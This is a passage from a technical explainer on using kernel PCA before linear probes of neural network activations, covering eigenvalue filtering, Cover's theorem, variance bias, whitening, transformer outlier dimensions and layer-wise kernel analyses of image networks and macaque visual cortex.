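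Pimentel and Cotterell measured this in Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish on two tasks, labelling parts of speech and the grammatical relations between words. They trained probes with up to two hidden layers on anywhere from one example to a whole annotated collection. With very little English data, activations from BERT and similar language models gave negative information about grammatical relations, meaning that a probe would have done better using only the label frequencies. The simpler fastText word vectors gave positive information from the same small samples. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute the difference to overfitting, because a probe with high-dimensional input and a weak prior can easily fit chance patterns in the sample.

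None of these experiments used PCA of any kind, but they suggest that kernel PCA could improve a linear probe both by making curved boundaries available and by reducing the number of weights. Ordinary PCA can only reduce the number of weights. If kernel PCA beats a probe on the full activations but only matches ordinary PCA with the same number of components, there is no evidence that the curved boundaries helped.

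Repeating the comparison with different amounts of training data, such as 500, 5,000 and 50,000 labelled activations, also helps to tell the two apart. An advantage due to having fewer weights should shrink as the data increase, because the probe on the full activations overfits less. An advantage due to curved boundaries should remain, since no amount of data allows a linear probe to solve XOR.

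### The pipeline as a single nonlinear probe

The projection formula makes it possible to write kernel PCA and the probe as one function. Let αᵢⱼ be the weight of training activation i in component j, and let v₁, …, v_d be the probe's weights. The probe's score is then

b + v₁z₁(h) + … + v_d z_d(h) = b′ + β₁k(h₁, h) + … + β_n k(h_n, h)

where βᵢ = v₁αᵢ₁ + … + v_dαᵢ_d and b′ absorbs the constants from centring. The right-hand side doesn't mention components at all. It is a nonlinear probe of the original activations. With a polynomial kernel of degree 2, its boundary is a quadratic surface, and with an RBF kernel it is a contour of a sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training activations.

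Kernel ridge regression produces a function of the same form, but it skips the components and fits the n weights βᵢ directly. It minimises the squared error plus a penalty γ times the squared length of the weight vector in feature space. It can use the labels to set all n weights, whereas kernel PCA restricts the weights to combinations of d patterns found without labels.

The two methods are easiest to compare through the eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … of the centred kernel matrix. Take numerical labels such as ±1 and subtract their average, so that they form a list y. This list is a sum of pieces, one along each eigenvector: y = (u₁·y)u₁ + (u₂·y)u₂ + …. Both methods fit the training labels by multiplying each piece by a factor and adding up the results. Kernel PCA followed by least squares uses a factor of 1 for the first d pieces and 0 for the rest. Kernel ridge regression uses

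λⱼ/(λⱼ + γ)

where λⱼ is the eigenvalue. This factor is close to 1 when λⱼ is much larger than γ and falls smoothly towards 0 as λⱼ shrinks. With a logistic loss the factors are no longer this simple, but a penalty still favours the components with large eigenvalues.

Analysts often combine the two filters by putting a ridge penalty on a linear probe that receives d components. The factor is then λⱼ/(λⱼ + γ) up to component d and 0 afterwards. If d = n − 1, all components are kept and the pipeline is exactly kernel ridge regression with a centred kernel.

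In the XOR example with the RBF kernel and σ² = 2, the label lies entirely along the third eigenvector, which has the smallest eigenvalue.

| Function | Eigenvalue | Two components, no penalty | Three components, no penalty | Kernel ridge, γ = 0.4 | Three components rescaled to variance 1, γ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.865 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| x₂ | 0.865 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
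| x₁x₂ | 0.400 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

With only two kernel PCA components, a linear probe can't recover the label. Kernel ridge regression predicts 0.5 and −0.5 instead of 1 and −1, but it still classifies every corner correctly, and would for any γ. Kernel PCA fails completely when the label depends on a component just past the cutoff, while ridge regression only weakens that component.

The hard cut removes noisy low-variance components without shrinking the leading components that carry the signal. To suppress hundreds of noisy components, ridge regression needs a large γ, which shrinks the leading ones too. Dicker, Foster and Hsu (2016), in *Kernel ridge vs. principal component regression*, analysed both filters for an uncentred kernel, with the cut at a minimum eigenvalue instead of a fixed number of components. They found that once the target function is smooth enough, further smoothness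 doesn't make ridge regression learn faster, an effect known as saturation that principal component regression avoids.

In one simulation, the target depended only on the five leading components. With 8,192 noisy examples, the error was 0.0034 for kernel ridge regression and 0.0003 for kernel principal component regression. This design is ideal for principal component regression, which keeps the leading components and discards the rest. On the real task of recognising splice sites in genetic sequences, ridge regression did better with one kernel and principal component regression with two others, and the errors were always within about 3% of each other.

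Neither experiment used network activations, so they don't prove that either method has an advantage for probing. Still, comparing kernel PCA with kernel ridge regression on the same kernel is useful in any study that uses kernel PCA. If the two score equally well, the gain over a linear probe comes from the kernel, and reducing to d components adds nothing to accuracy.

### When rescaling the components matters

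Some analysts divide each kernel PCA coordinate by its standard deviation before training the probe, so that all coordinates have the same variance. This does not change the predictions of an unpenalised probe with a unique best fit, because changing its weights can undo any rescaling. Almudévar and Ortega list this invariance to invertible linear maps as a property of linear regression.

A penalty on large weights changes that. In the original scaling, the penalty falls mostly on low-variance components. After rescaling, every component receives the same factor, as in the last column of the table. The probe can then use the product x₁x₂ as readily as x₁ or x₂, but it can also use hundreds of noisy components just as readily, and the choice of d is then the only protection against them.

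Stopping training early has a similar effect to a penalty. Gradient descent from zero weights fits high-variance coordinates first, and Dicker and colleagues include a form of gradient descent in the same class of filters as ridge regression. When a probe can separate the training classes perfectly, many probes fit equally well, and the scale of the coordinates also influences which one training reaches. A study that compares kernel PCA with ordinary PCA should therefore treat the coordinates from both in the same way.

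### How many labellings a probe can fit

With an RBF kernel, perfect accuracy on the training data can be meaningless, because a linear probe on all the kernel principal components can fit any labels. The kernel matrix of n distinct activations has n positive eigenvalues at any bandwidth, and centring removes one dimension, which leaves n − 1 components. With its constant, the probe therefore has n adjustable numbers to fit n labels, and the resulting equations always have a solution.

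The probe may need very large weights. Fitting the XOR labels requires a weight of about 3.2 on the third component when σ² = 2, but about 101 when σ = 10, because the component's eigenvalue is much smaller. A penalty on large weights would prevent the probe from using such a weight. Without a penalty, only the number of components limits the probe.

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, used that number to work out how many of the 2ⁿ ways to label n points with two classes a flat boundary can separate. This report preceded the 1965 paper usually cited for the result. Cover assumed general position, which for a probe with d coordinates and a constant means that no d + 1 points lie on one flat surface of dimension d − 1. In a plane, for example, no three points may lie on a line.

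The proof adds one point at a time, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short version for boundaries through the origin in D dimensions. Let C(n, D) be the number of separable labellings of n points. Take one of them and add a new point. If some boundary that separates the old points passes through the new one, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, and the old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so C(n, D − 1) of the old labellings yield two. Therefore

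C(n + 1, D) = C(n, D) + C(n, D − 1)

A constant in the probe acts as one extra coordinate that always equals 1, so a probe on d components has D = d + 1. Solving the recursion gives

C(n, d + 1) = 2[(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d)]

For the four corners of the XOR square and d = 2, this is 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The two exceptions are the XOR labelling and its reverse. With d = 3, all 16 are separable.

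When n = 2(d + 1), the bracket contains the first half of a symmetric row of binomial coefficients, so exactly half of all labellings are separable. With 100 components, this happens at 202 training activations. The separable fraction drops sharply around this point. A probe can separate more than 99.99% of random labellings of 150 activations, but fewer than one in a hundred million labellings of 300 activations.

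Cover's theorem also applies to nonlinear feature maps. For a given number of activations in general position, the number of labellings a probe can separate depends only on its number of features. A linear probe on a layer with 4,096 units can separate half of all possible labellings of 8,194 such activations. A probe on 4,096 kernel PCA components can separate no more labellings, but it separates different ones, so a gain on real labels would mean that the kernel features suit those labels better. A probe with more components than the layer has units can also separate more labellings than a linear probe on that layer.

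In the XOR example, the single component from (x·y)² places the four corners at only two positions, so a probe on it can separate just 4 of the 16 possible labellings, compared with 14 for a probe on the original activations. The probe on the kernel component succeeds despite being less flexible because the correct labelling happens to be one of its four.

General position fails here because pairs of corners coincide. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that it usually fails for data concentrated on low-dimensional structures, as many researchers believe real data are. They proved that fewer labellings are then separable than Cover's formula gives, so the formula is an upper limit. They also redefined capacity for such data as the largest sample size at which at least half the labellings are separable for almost every possible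 sample. A sample could come entirely from one part of the data, so the capacity is twice the number of dimensions that the flattest part spans after the feature map. A kernel that makes this part span more dimensions raises the capacity.

A perfect fit to a small training set is also weak evidence that the probe will classify new activations correctly. Cover called a new point ambiguous if two boundaries that both separate the training set put it in different classes. For random separable labellings and large d, nearly every new point is ambiguous until n exceeds 2(d + 1). Beyond that, the ambiguous share is roughly 1/(n/(d + 1) − 1), which is about one in nine at ten training activations per adjustable number. Real classes are easier because activations with the same label tend to cluster and training methods tend to place the boundary midway between the classes, and Cover's analysis includes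 neither effect.

Xu and colleagues derived a related bound on the error in estimating usable information from a sample. The bound typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, but it is looser for families of probes that can fit random noise well. Adding components therefore increases the information a probe could use in principle but makes the estimate from a given sample less reliable.

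### What a gain on held-out data establishes

Testing on held-out data prevents memorisation from inflating the accuracy, provided that the analyst chose the kernel, the bandwidth and d without using those data. Suppose a label has two equally common values, and a linear probe classifies 70% of held-out activations correctly, rising to 85% with kernel PCA. With 1,000 test examples, the standard error of each figure is between 1 and 1.5 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the improvement.

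The 85% accuracy is possible only if the activations contain at least 0.39 bits of information about the label. The 70% accuracy requires at least 0.12 bits, but this is only a lower limit on what the activations contain. By the data-processing inequality, kernel PCA cannot add information about the label, so the full 0.39 bits must have been in the activations before the transformation.

The gain also shows that the kernel pipeline predicts this label better than the original linear probe did, for this layer and this amount of training data. Another linear probe might still do better than the original, which may have overfitted or had a badly chosen penalty. If a well-tuned linear probe stays near 70% as the training set grows, both on its own and after ordinary PCA with the same number of components, the curved boundaries are the more likely explanation.

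Even then, the pipeline may have computed the label from simpler facts, as with disc colour in the Othello network. The original text usually contains the information too, so a powerful enough probe could recover the label from the text alone. Some researchers still argue for always using the best available probe, while others use control tasks, which measure how well the same probe learns arbitrary labels. Both sides could accept a higher held-out score and still disagree about whether the network represents the property.

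## Why high-variance structure comes first

Kernel PCA orders its components by variance, without using labels. An analyst who keeps only the leading components therefore assumes that the property of interest accounts for a fair amount of the variation among the activations. This assumption is sometimes safe, but it fails when the network stores the property in a direction along which its activations vary little.

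### A label in the small coordinate

Suppose four activations lie at (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1), (−1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and the label is the sign of the second coordinate. The first coordinate varies much more than the second but is unrelated to the label. A linear probe on the original activations can get every label right by using only the second coordinate.

With an RBF kernel and σ = 1, two points that differ only in the first coordinate have the kernel value a = exp(−2) ≈ 0.135. Two points that differ only in the second have b = exp(−0.02) ≈ 0.980. After centring, the eigenvalues are

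nuisance x₁: (1 − a)(1 + b) ≈ 1.71

label x₂: (1 + a)(1 − b) ≈ 0.022

product x₁x₂: (1 − a)(1 − b) ≈ 0.017

The nuisance accounts for 97.7% of the variance, so an analyst who keeps 95% of the variance keeps one component. Points with opposite labels then coincide, and no probe can do better than guessing. Keeping a second component restores the label, but its coordinate is only ±0.075, versus ±0.65 for the nuisance, so a probe with a penalty on large weights will make little use of it.

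The nuisance comes before the label at every bandwidth σ, because b is always larger than a. A small bandwidth narrows the gap, with eigenvalues of 1.14 for the nuisance and 0.86 for the label at σ = 0.1. But on real activations, a bandwidth that small may leave each point similar only to itself.

### When the label is smooth under the kernel

*On Relevant Dimensions in Kernel Feature Spaces* (Braun, Buhmann and Müller, 2008) gives the argument for trusting the leading components. It splits the training labels into Y = G + N, where G contains the expected label at each activation and N is the remaining noise, such as annotators' mistakes. It then examines how G and N each spread over the eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … of the uncentred kernel matrix.

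Label noise spreads evenly across the eigenvectors because they depend only on the activations, not on which labels are wrong. If the label errors are independent, the variance of uᵢ·N, the noise along eigenvector uᵢ, is at most that of the noisiest label. Keeping d of the n components therefore keeps only about d/n of the noise.

G behaves differently if the label is smooth under the kernel. Let g(h) be the average label at activation h. Braun and colleagues assume that g is itself a kernel-weighted average of some other function f:

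g(h) = average over activations h′ of k(h, h′)·f(h′)

This averaging multiplies the part of f along each component by that component's eigenvalue, so it shrinks whatever f contains along low-variance components. With unlimited data, the label's coefficients must therefore fall at least as fast as the eigenvalues do. The main theorem carries this over to a finite sample. With high probability, for every component at once,

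(1/√n)·|uᵢ·G| ≤ C·lᵢ + E

where lᵢ is the eigenvalue of component i divided by n. E is a small error that comes from cutting off an infinite series. Cutting it off later makes E smaller but C larger.

The theorem also requires a bounded kernel, such as the RBF kernel, and a large enough sample. The eigenvalues in the unlimited-data limit must fall faster than i^(−5/2), and for smooth kernels they usually fall much faster. The condition on g is harder to meet. A continuous kernel can only produce a continuous g, so a label that flips abruptly where two classes touch does not satisfy the condition. The bound then does not apply, and the label may need a great many components.

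Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the label comes early, because C can be large. In the four-point example, every function satisfies the condition on g. C would have to be at least 2.3 if the label were the sign of the nuisance coordinate, but it has to be at least 178 for the actual label.

On the benchmark data sets that Braun and colleagues tried, the leading components usually sufficed. One of them, called "banana", has two interlocking curved classes in a plane and 400 training points. In one sample, the test error was lowest with the first 34 components and rose again as further components added noise. To choose d without test data, they computed each label coefficient uᵢ·Y and looked for the point where the coefficients sink to a level floor. Their estimate is the d that minimises

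d·log s₁² + (n − d)·log s₂²

where s₁² is the average squared coefficient among the first d components and s₂² is the average among the rest. For the banana data this gave a typical d of 24. Ordinary least squares on those components had a test error of 11.3%, against 11.5% for a support vector machine, a standard kernel classifier that uses the whole feature space. Across 13 data sets, the estimate ranged from 2 to 272.

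The same estimate can help explain a poor score. Braun and colleagues took 100 samples of a fast sine wave with little noise and 100 samples of a slowly varying curve with a lot of noise. Kernel ridge regression had an error of about 44% of the variance on both. The slow curve needed only 9 components, while the fast wave needed 25 or 50, depending on the estimation method. With 1,000 samples, the error on the fast wave fell to 2.4%. A property that seems absent after kernel PCA may likewise vary too quickly for the available data.

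Braun and colleagues argue that if a low-variance component contributes much to the labels, the contribution can only be noise. That follows if the kernel suits the problem, but in the four-point example it would lead the analyst to discard the component that contains the answer. Held-out data can show whether a component fits noise, since one that does won't improve predictions on new activations. Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011), in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, cited the theorem to justify judging network layers by their leading components.

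### Networks that compute with low-variance directions

Trained networks can produce the unfavourable case on their own. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 bits to output two properties at once. The easy property was the value of a single bit, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other bits were ones (their sum modulo 2). The networks learned both perfectly, including on new inputs.

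The network reads both properties from its last hidden layer in the same way, with a linear output for each. But according to the follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*, the easy property explains over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components shows two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy property, and no visible trace of the hard one.

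Lampinen and colleagues then kept only the leading components and let the network finish its computation from those. With two components, its accuracy on the easy property was still perfect, but its accuracy on the hard property stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When they discarded the leading components instead, accuracy on the easy property fell first. In networks trained on more easy properties, each extra one pushed the hard property down by one component, from the third with one easy property to the sixth with four, and a real language model represents far more than five properties.

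This analysis used ordinary PCA, so it does not test kernel PCA. There is little reason to expect an RBF kernel to reverse the order, since it also gives most weight to whatever separates the activations most widely. Lampinen and colleagues also tried t-SNE, a nonlinear plotting method that concentrates on near neighbours. It showed the hard property more clearly when there was one easy property, but with four easy properties the hard one was again difficult to see.

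The network used the low-variance direction to answer questions about the hard property. When Lampinen and colleagues pushed the activations along this direction, the network changed its answer about the hard property but not about the easy one. This took a smaller push than changing the answer about the easy property, as one would expect if the hard property's two values lie closer together.

Part of the imbalance arises because networks learn the easy property first, and training the hard one first narrows the gap. Another part arises because a nonlinear function can be computed in several ways, which can scatter its variance over several patterns. Frequency also matters. A property present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them. The bias towards easy properties is not universal. In ResNet image networks classifying single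 objects, shape took up more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn. In some small networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, the hard property took up slightly more variance. So an analyst can't correct for the bias just by assuming that hard properties take up the least variance.

An analyst who ignored variance and gave every direction equal weight would mostly be studying noise. In the 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues point out that a network with two outputs can use at most two dimensions of its last hidden layer, so the others don't affect its behaviour. Interventions help to confirm that a direction matters, but researchers usually use PCA or a similar method to choose which directions to test, so they may never test a direction that PCA misses.

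### Rescaling changes what appears recoverable

The ranking depends on the units used for the activations. The table shows the four-point example again, with σ fixed at 1 and only the scale of the second coordinate changed.

| Activations | Nuisance x₁ | Label x₂ | Product x₁x₂ | What the first component contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (±1, ±0.1) | 1.71 | 0.022 | 0.017 | the nuisance |
| (±1, ±1) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.75 | an arbitrary mixture |
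| (±1, ±2) | 0.86 | 1.13 | 0.86 | the label |

All three sets of activations contain the same information, and an unpenalised linear probe on both coordinates recovers both properties perfectly from each set. An analyst who kept only one component would wrongly conclude that the activations in the first row lack the label and that those in the last row lack the other property.

The scale of a unit's activations need not reflect the unit's importance to the computation. Suppose a unit replaces negative values with zero. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 20 makes its activations 20 times larger, and dividing its outgoing weights by 20 keeps the network's output the same for every input. Yet kernel PCA with a fixed number of components can find a property in one version of the network and miss it in the other. Training favours some scales over others, so scale isn't arbitrary, but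 it is only weak evidence of what matters to the computation.

Changing the encoding can have the same effect on real data. The splice-site task from genetics, which Dicker and colleagues also used, is to predict whether a stretch of DNA contains the border of a coding region. The standard data set encodes the bases A, C, G and T as the numbers 1 to 4, which places C nearer to G than A is to T for no biological reason. Using an RBF kernel on these numbers, Braun and colleagues estimated that the label needed 87 components, and the test error was 12.9%. When they gave each base its own coordinate, which left the information unchanged, the estimate fell to 11 components and the error to 7.6%.

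### Standardising and whitening

The simplest remedy is to standardise each unit by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This turns the first row of the table into the second, and a probe on two components can then recover the label.

Standardising works here because each property has its own unit. Suppose instead that one unit carries x₁ + x₂ and the other x₁ − x₂. Both units then have a variance of 1.01, so standardising barely changes them, and the nuisance direction still has 100 times the variance of the label direction. Whitening handles this case by rotating the activations to their principal components and dividing each by its standard deviation, so that every direction has a variance of one. Ordinary PCA can then no longer rank directions by variance, and an RBF kernel can rank them only by finer features of the data, such as clusters.

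Whitening can also help without any kernel, because a penalty on a linear probe's weights otherwise favours high-variance directions. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, using a simulation with 1,000 examples. They gave the probe a small coordinate that tracked the label and a coordinate five times larger that agreed with the label in only 90% of training cases. The ordinary probe relied on the larger coordinate and did badly when that coordinate no longer agreed with the label. The probe on whitened data was almost perfect as long as there were fewer noise coordinates than examples.

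Whitening also amplifies noise, because it scales up low-variance units whether or not they carry signal. If we add 98 units to the four-point example, each carrying only random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, a difference in label adds 0.04 to the squared distance between two activations. The noise adds 0.020 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.003, so the label's effect is easy to detect. After standardising, a difference in label adds 4, but the noise adds 196 on average, with a standard deviation of about 28. Because every unit now has the same variance, the analyst may have to keep about a hundred components to be sure of including the label, whereas two were enough before.

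Real networks show the same shift. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, examined six image encoders on 5,000 photographs. Before whitening, the leading directions accounted for 66–69% of an activation's squared length. Afterwards they accounted for 9–27%, and the rest came from directions that had almost no variance before whitening. Distances between whitened activations therefore depend mostly on these low-variance directions.

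If the number of training activations is at most one more than the number of units, whitening usually puts every pair of them at exactly the same distance. Kernel PCA then returns arbitrary directions, as it does with a very small bandwidth. For a layer with 4,096 units, this happens with any sample of up to 4,097 activations in general position. With somewhat larger samples, whitening still inflates noise badly.

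A milder version adds a small constant ε to each variance before dividing. In the example with 98 noisy units, ε = 0.001 raises the label's variance to 0.91 but each noise unit's only to 0.09. This works because ε lies between the two original variances, 0.01 and 0.0001. An analyst without labels has no sure way to find such a value. Holstege and colleagues use a more elaborate correction that adjusts each variance separately, while *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adds a stabilising term for the same reason.

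Whether whitening improves accuracy depends on the test data. In *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024), whitening lowered classification accuracy for all eight embedding models on all seven data sets, by as much as 11 points. The loss grew with the number of dimensions, which is consistent with amplified noise. Holstege and colleagues saw gains because their test data broke a correlation, present in the training data, between the label and a high-variance nuisance feature. When that correlation also holds in the test data, relying on it improves the score. Neither comparison involved kernel PCA, so a study that uses it needs its own comparison of the probe on raw, standardised and whitened activations, with the same number of components.

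### Outlier dimensions in transformers

Scale is a particular problem in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), every trained transformer examined so far has a handful of coordinates hundreds or thousands of times larger than is typical. These massive activations occur at a single token position, usually the start of the text, and barely change from one input to the next. They influence how the network distributes its attention over the text, and removing them can make the model worse, but they carry little information about the content of any particular sentence.

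*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent these outliers by giving small models a separate, protected channel for their output, but the outliers reappeared inside the new channel. A different optimiser did prevent the usual outliers in a model with 1.4 billion weights, so they depend on training conditions and are not an inevitable result of size.

Other outlier dimensions vary across tokens, and these distort distances most. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied four older models with 768 units per layer and found that one to five units dominated both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. In the last layer of XLNet, deleting one unit changed the similarities so much that the new values explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones. Yet setting the dominant units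 to zero hardly affected the predictions of XLNet or GPT-2. These units responded mainly to full stops and to the first position in the text. Standardising the units made word similarities agree better with human judgements, except in the early layers of BERT.

More recent figures look less extreme. Across the language models in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest dimension accounts for about 9% of the variance on average, and the top five account for 19%. A dimension with 9% of the variance can still cause most of the variation in an RBF kernel's values. Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent, normally distributed units, and one of them has 9% of the total variance. That unit contributes only 9% of the average squared distance between two activations, but about 98% of the variation in squared distance from pair to pair. The other 4,095 units together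 add nearly the same amount to every squared distance, so differences in the kernel's values come almost entirely from the one outlier. Correlations among the other units would reduce the outlier's share of this variation.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 language models for grammatical endings such as plural and past tense. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a very small number of ordinary principal components covered 95% of the variance. The largest activations in the smaller Qwen2.5 model reached about 8,000, compared with 30–40 in Llama-3-8B. Linear probes on the full activations still identified English endings with roughly 90% accuracy or more at every layer. Reducing those middle layers to 95% of their variance before probing would have kept the outliers but might well have removed the information needed to identify the endings.

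A constant outlier cancels out of every distance, so it does not affect an RBF kernel if all the activations come from the same token position. If the recordings mix positions, the start tokens form a distant cluster, and the first component may only separate them from the other tokens. Polynomial kernels are affected even by a constant outlier, because a coordinate fixed at M adds M² to every inner product, which turns (x·y)² into (x·y + M²)² on the remaining coordinates. For the XOR points, (x·y)² without the outlier recovers only the product of x₁ and x₂. With an outlier of M = 100, x₁ and x₂ would each have an eigenvalue 10,000 times larger than that of their product. Subtracting the mean activation before computing the kernel removes this effect, but centring the kernel matrix afterwards does not.

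## Probing studies that reduce dimension first

Studies that reduced real activations before fitting a simple predictor have found that keeping only the leading components sometimes hides a property the network uses and sometimes loses almost nothing. The studies that used kernel PCA were on image recognition, while recent work on language models has used ordinary PCA.

### Kernel PCA at every layer

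In *Layer-wise analysis of deep networks with Gaussian kernels* (2010), Montavon, Braun and Müller applied RBF kernel PCA to the activations at each layer, kept the d leading components and fitted a linear model to predict the image's class from them. They then plotted the misclassification rate, e(d), against d. A curve that drops quickly means a few components are enough for the task.

They compared three kinds of network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the plain network, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The pretrained network has the same layout but starts from weights learned without labels. The convolutional network applies the same small filters across the image. They trained each network on 45,000 digits and used another 5,000 to choose its settings. For the kernel analysis, they used 10,000 other digits, 2,500 to compute the components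 and 7,500 to measure the error.

In all three networks, deeper layers needed fewer components to reach a given error. With 16 components, the plain network's error fell from the first layers onwards, whereas most of the improvement in the pretrained and convolutional networks came in their last layers.

Montavon and colleagues also analysed networks not trained on labels. With random weights, the 16-component error rose from layer to layer in the plain network, but the first layers of the convolutional network lowered it slightly, so part of a layer's score can come from the architecture alone. Alain and Bengio's linear probes improved across the untrained layers of a digit network. A linear probe can gain from almost any nonlinear layer, but a random layer helps an RBF kernel less because the kernel is already nonlinear.

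In another test, the networks learned to detect whether a digit had been rotated or flipped. The early layers of the pretrained and convolutional networks also made digit recognition easier. The plain network's layers made it harder, even more than layers with random weights did. The digit's identity may still have been present in the activations, but beyond the sixteenth component. Montavon and colleagues note that a model with more components, applied to the raw pixels, might do as well as a small model applied to the network's output. Their curves measure how compactly an RBF kernel captures the label, not whether the activations contain it.

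In 2011 Montavon and colleagues extended the analysis to photographs. They used 10,000 greyscale images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object, such as cats and trucks, along with 10,000 images of digits. They trained each network on its 10,000 images until it misclassified 2.5% of them, so that all the networks would fit their data equally well. They then computed the kernel components from the same images. For each d they tried three bandwidths, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the distances between activations, and kept the one with the lowest error.

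Deeper layers again needed fewer components. With ten components, the plain network separated the digits mostly in its first layers but the photographs only in its last. The pretrained and convolutional networks separated the digits in their last layers and the photographs over several layers. The paper concludes that a network's structure controls how fast the solution forms from layer to layer.

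Training settings had a similar influence, though. In the plain network, a higher learning rate, longer training, smaller layers or a stronger penalty on large weights each shifted more of the digit task to the first layers. In the doctoral thesis *On Layer-Wise Representations in Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon (2013) produced the same shift by making training noisier, for example by computing each update from a single image. The digit and photograph versions of the plain network differed in width and in their units' nonlinear function, which could also explain the contrast between the two data sets.

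### How far to trust the error curves

In their 2011 study, Montavon and colleagues report two curves for every layer. They get the lower curve by fitting and testing the linear model on all 10,000 images, and the upper one by fitting it on half of the images and testing it on the other half. They treat the curves as approximate bounds on the error that the d-component model would reach with unlimited data. The gap between the curves indicates how much the linear model overfits.

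The bounds do not account for overfitting by the network itself, which was trained on both halves of the images and their labels. A linear model fitted on one half can therefore succeed on the other because the network has already learned the answers for both. This matters little for digits, where versions of these networks trained on the full collection misclassified only 0.9% to 1.6% of new images. For photographs, the corresponding error rates were 48.1% for the plain network, 46.8% for the pretrained one and 32.4% for the convolutional one. A network that misclassifies 2.5% of its training photographs and perhaps 40% of new ones has memorised a great deal, and its memorised answers count as successes in the upper curve.

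This bias probably grows with depth, because the last layers are closest to the labels the network has learned. It would therefore exaggerate the trend the study reports. The 2010 analysis avoids this bias by using unseen digits and found the same trend, so the result for digits is well supported. The result for photographs needs a test on new images.

Computing the components from all 10,000 images is a smaller concern. Kernel PCA doesn't use the labels, so it can't leak the held-out labels to the linear model. But each held-out image helped determine the components, which may therefore describe it better than they would describe a new image. The difference can be large with a narrow kernel, because a component can then represent little more than one of the images used to compute it. Such a component would rarely be among the ten kept when there are 10,000 images. The 2010 study has no such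 overlap, since it computed the components from 2,500 digits and projected the other 7,500 onto them.

Choosing the bandwidth by its error also makes the curves too optimistic. If the true error were 10% at all three bandwidths and the estimates varied independently, the lowest estimate would be about 0.3 percentage points too low on average. The 2010 study chose among nine bandwidths using the 7,500 test digits, which would give a bias of about half a point under the same assumptions. The actual bias is smaller because the estimates come from the same images and so rise and fall together. The bias also affects every layer similarly, so it can hardly create a steady improvement with depth. Montavon and colleagues found that the bandwidth had little effect.

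Neither study centred the kernel matrix, so the first component largely reflects the average. That component can still be useful, because the formula for the logistic model has no constant term and a nearly constant component can serve as one. Montavon later defended the choice, arguing that centring makes little difference when there are many components and may discard useful information.

The thesis also explains how to read the curves. With least squares, the error left after d components is the sum of the squared label coefficients on the remaining components. Once the first components have captured the signal, only label noise remains, spread evenly over the rest, so the error falls in a straight line. The line's slope measures the noise, and the point where it begins gives the number of components the task needs. Montavon applied this to 1,000 test digits close to a boundary between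 classes. When each image also contained a faint second digit, the line began at about 100 components, and its slope was gentler in deeper layers. In a convolutional network, the filters mainly reduced the noise, and the pooling layer mainly reduced the number of components.

Kulkarni and Karande (2017), in *Layer-wise training of deep networks using kernel similarity*, used the same analysis to judge a new training method. They trained one layer at a time to bring the RBF kernel between two images close to one if the images shared a class and close to zero otherwise. They then ran kernel PCA on 5,000 training images, with the bandwidth fixed at one, and plotted training and test error separately. Both errors fell with depth on digits and photographs. Fixing the bandwidth removes one source of optimistic bias, but the training method optimises almost the same quantity that the analysis measures.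 Only the test curves are informative, because the improvement on training images was close to guaranteed.

These studies show that layers rearrange the data so that fewer kernel components are needed. None of them compared the kernel version with a linear probe on the original activations or on ordinary principal components, so they don't show that the kernel made anything readable that a linear probe would have missed.

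### Comparing networks with the visual cortex

Neuroscientists adopted the method because they expected it to give stable results from a few thousand images, about as many as they can show to an animal. Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2013), in *The Neural Representation Benchmark and its Evaluation on Brain and Machine*, recorded from two macaque monkeys viewing pictures of animals, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. Electrodes measured activity at 128 sites in V4, an intermediate stage of the visual system, and at 168 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a later stage. The vector for each image listed how strongly each site responded between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared, averaged over 28 to 51 presentations.

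The pictures came at three levels of difficulty. The objects had a fixed position, size and pose at the lowest level, and all three varied more at each higher level. Cadieu and colleagues ran RBF kernel PCA on the responses, fitted the categories by least squares and plotted accuracy, defined as one minus the squared error, against the share of components kept. They used the area under this curve to summarise each set of responses, and also computed this area for several computer models, including AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

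| Source of the activations | Low variation | Medium variation | High variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the early visual cortex | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| V4, 128 sites | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| V4, extrapolated to more sites | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| IT cortex, 168 sites | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| IT cortex, extrapolated to more sites | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| AlexNet, 4,096 units | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

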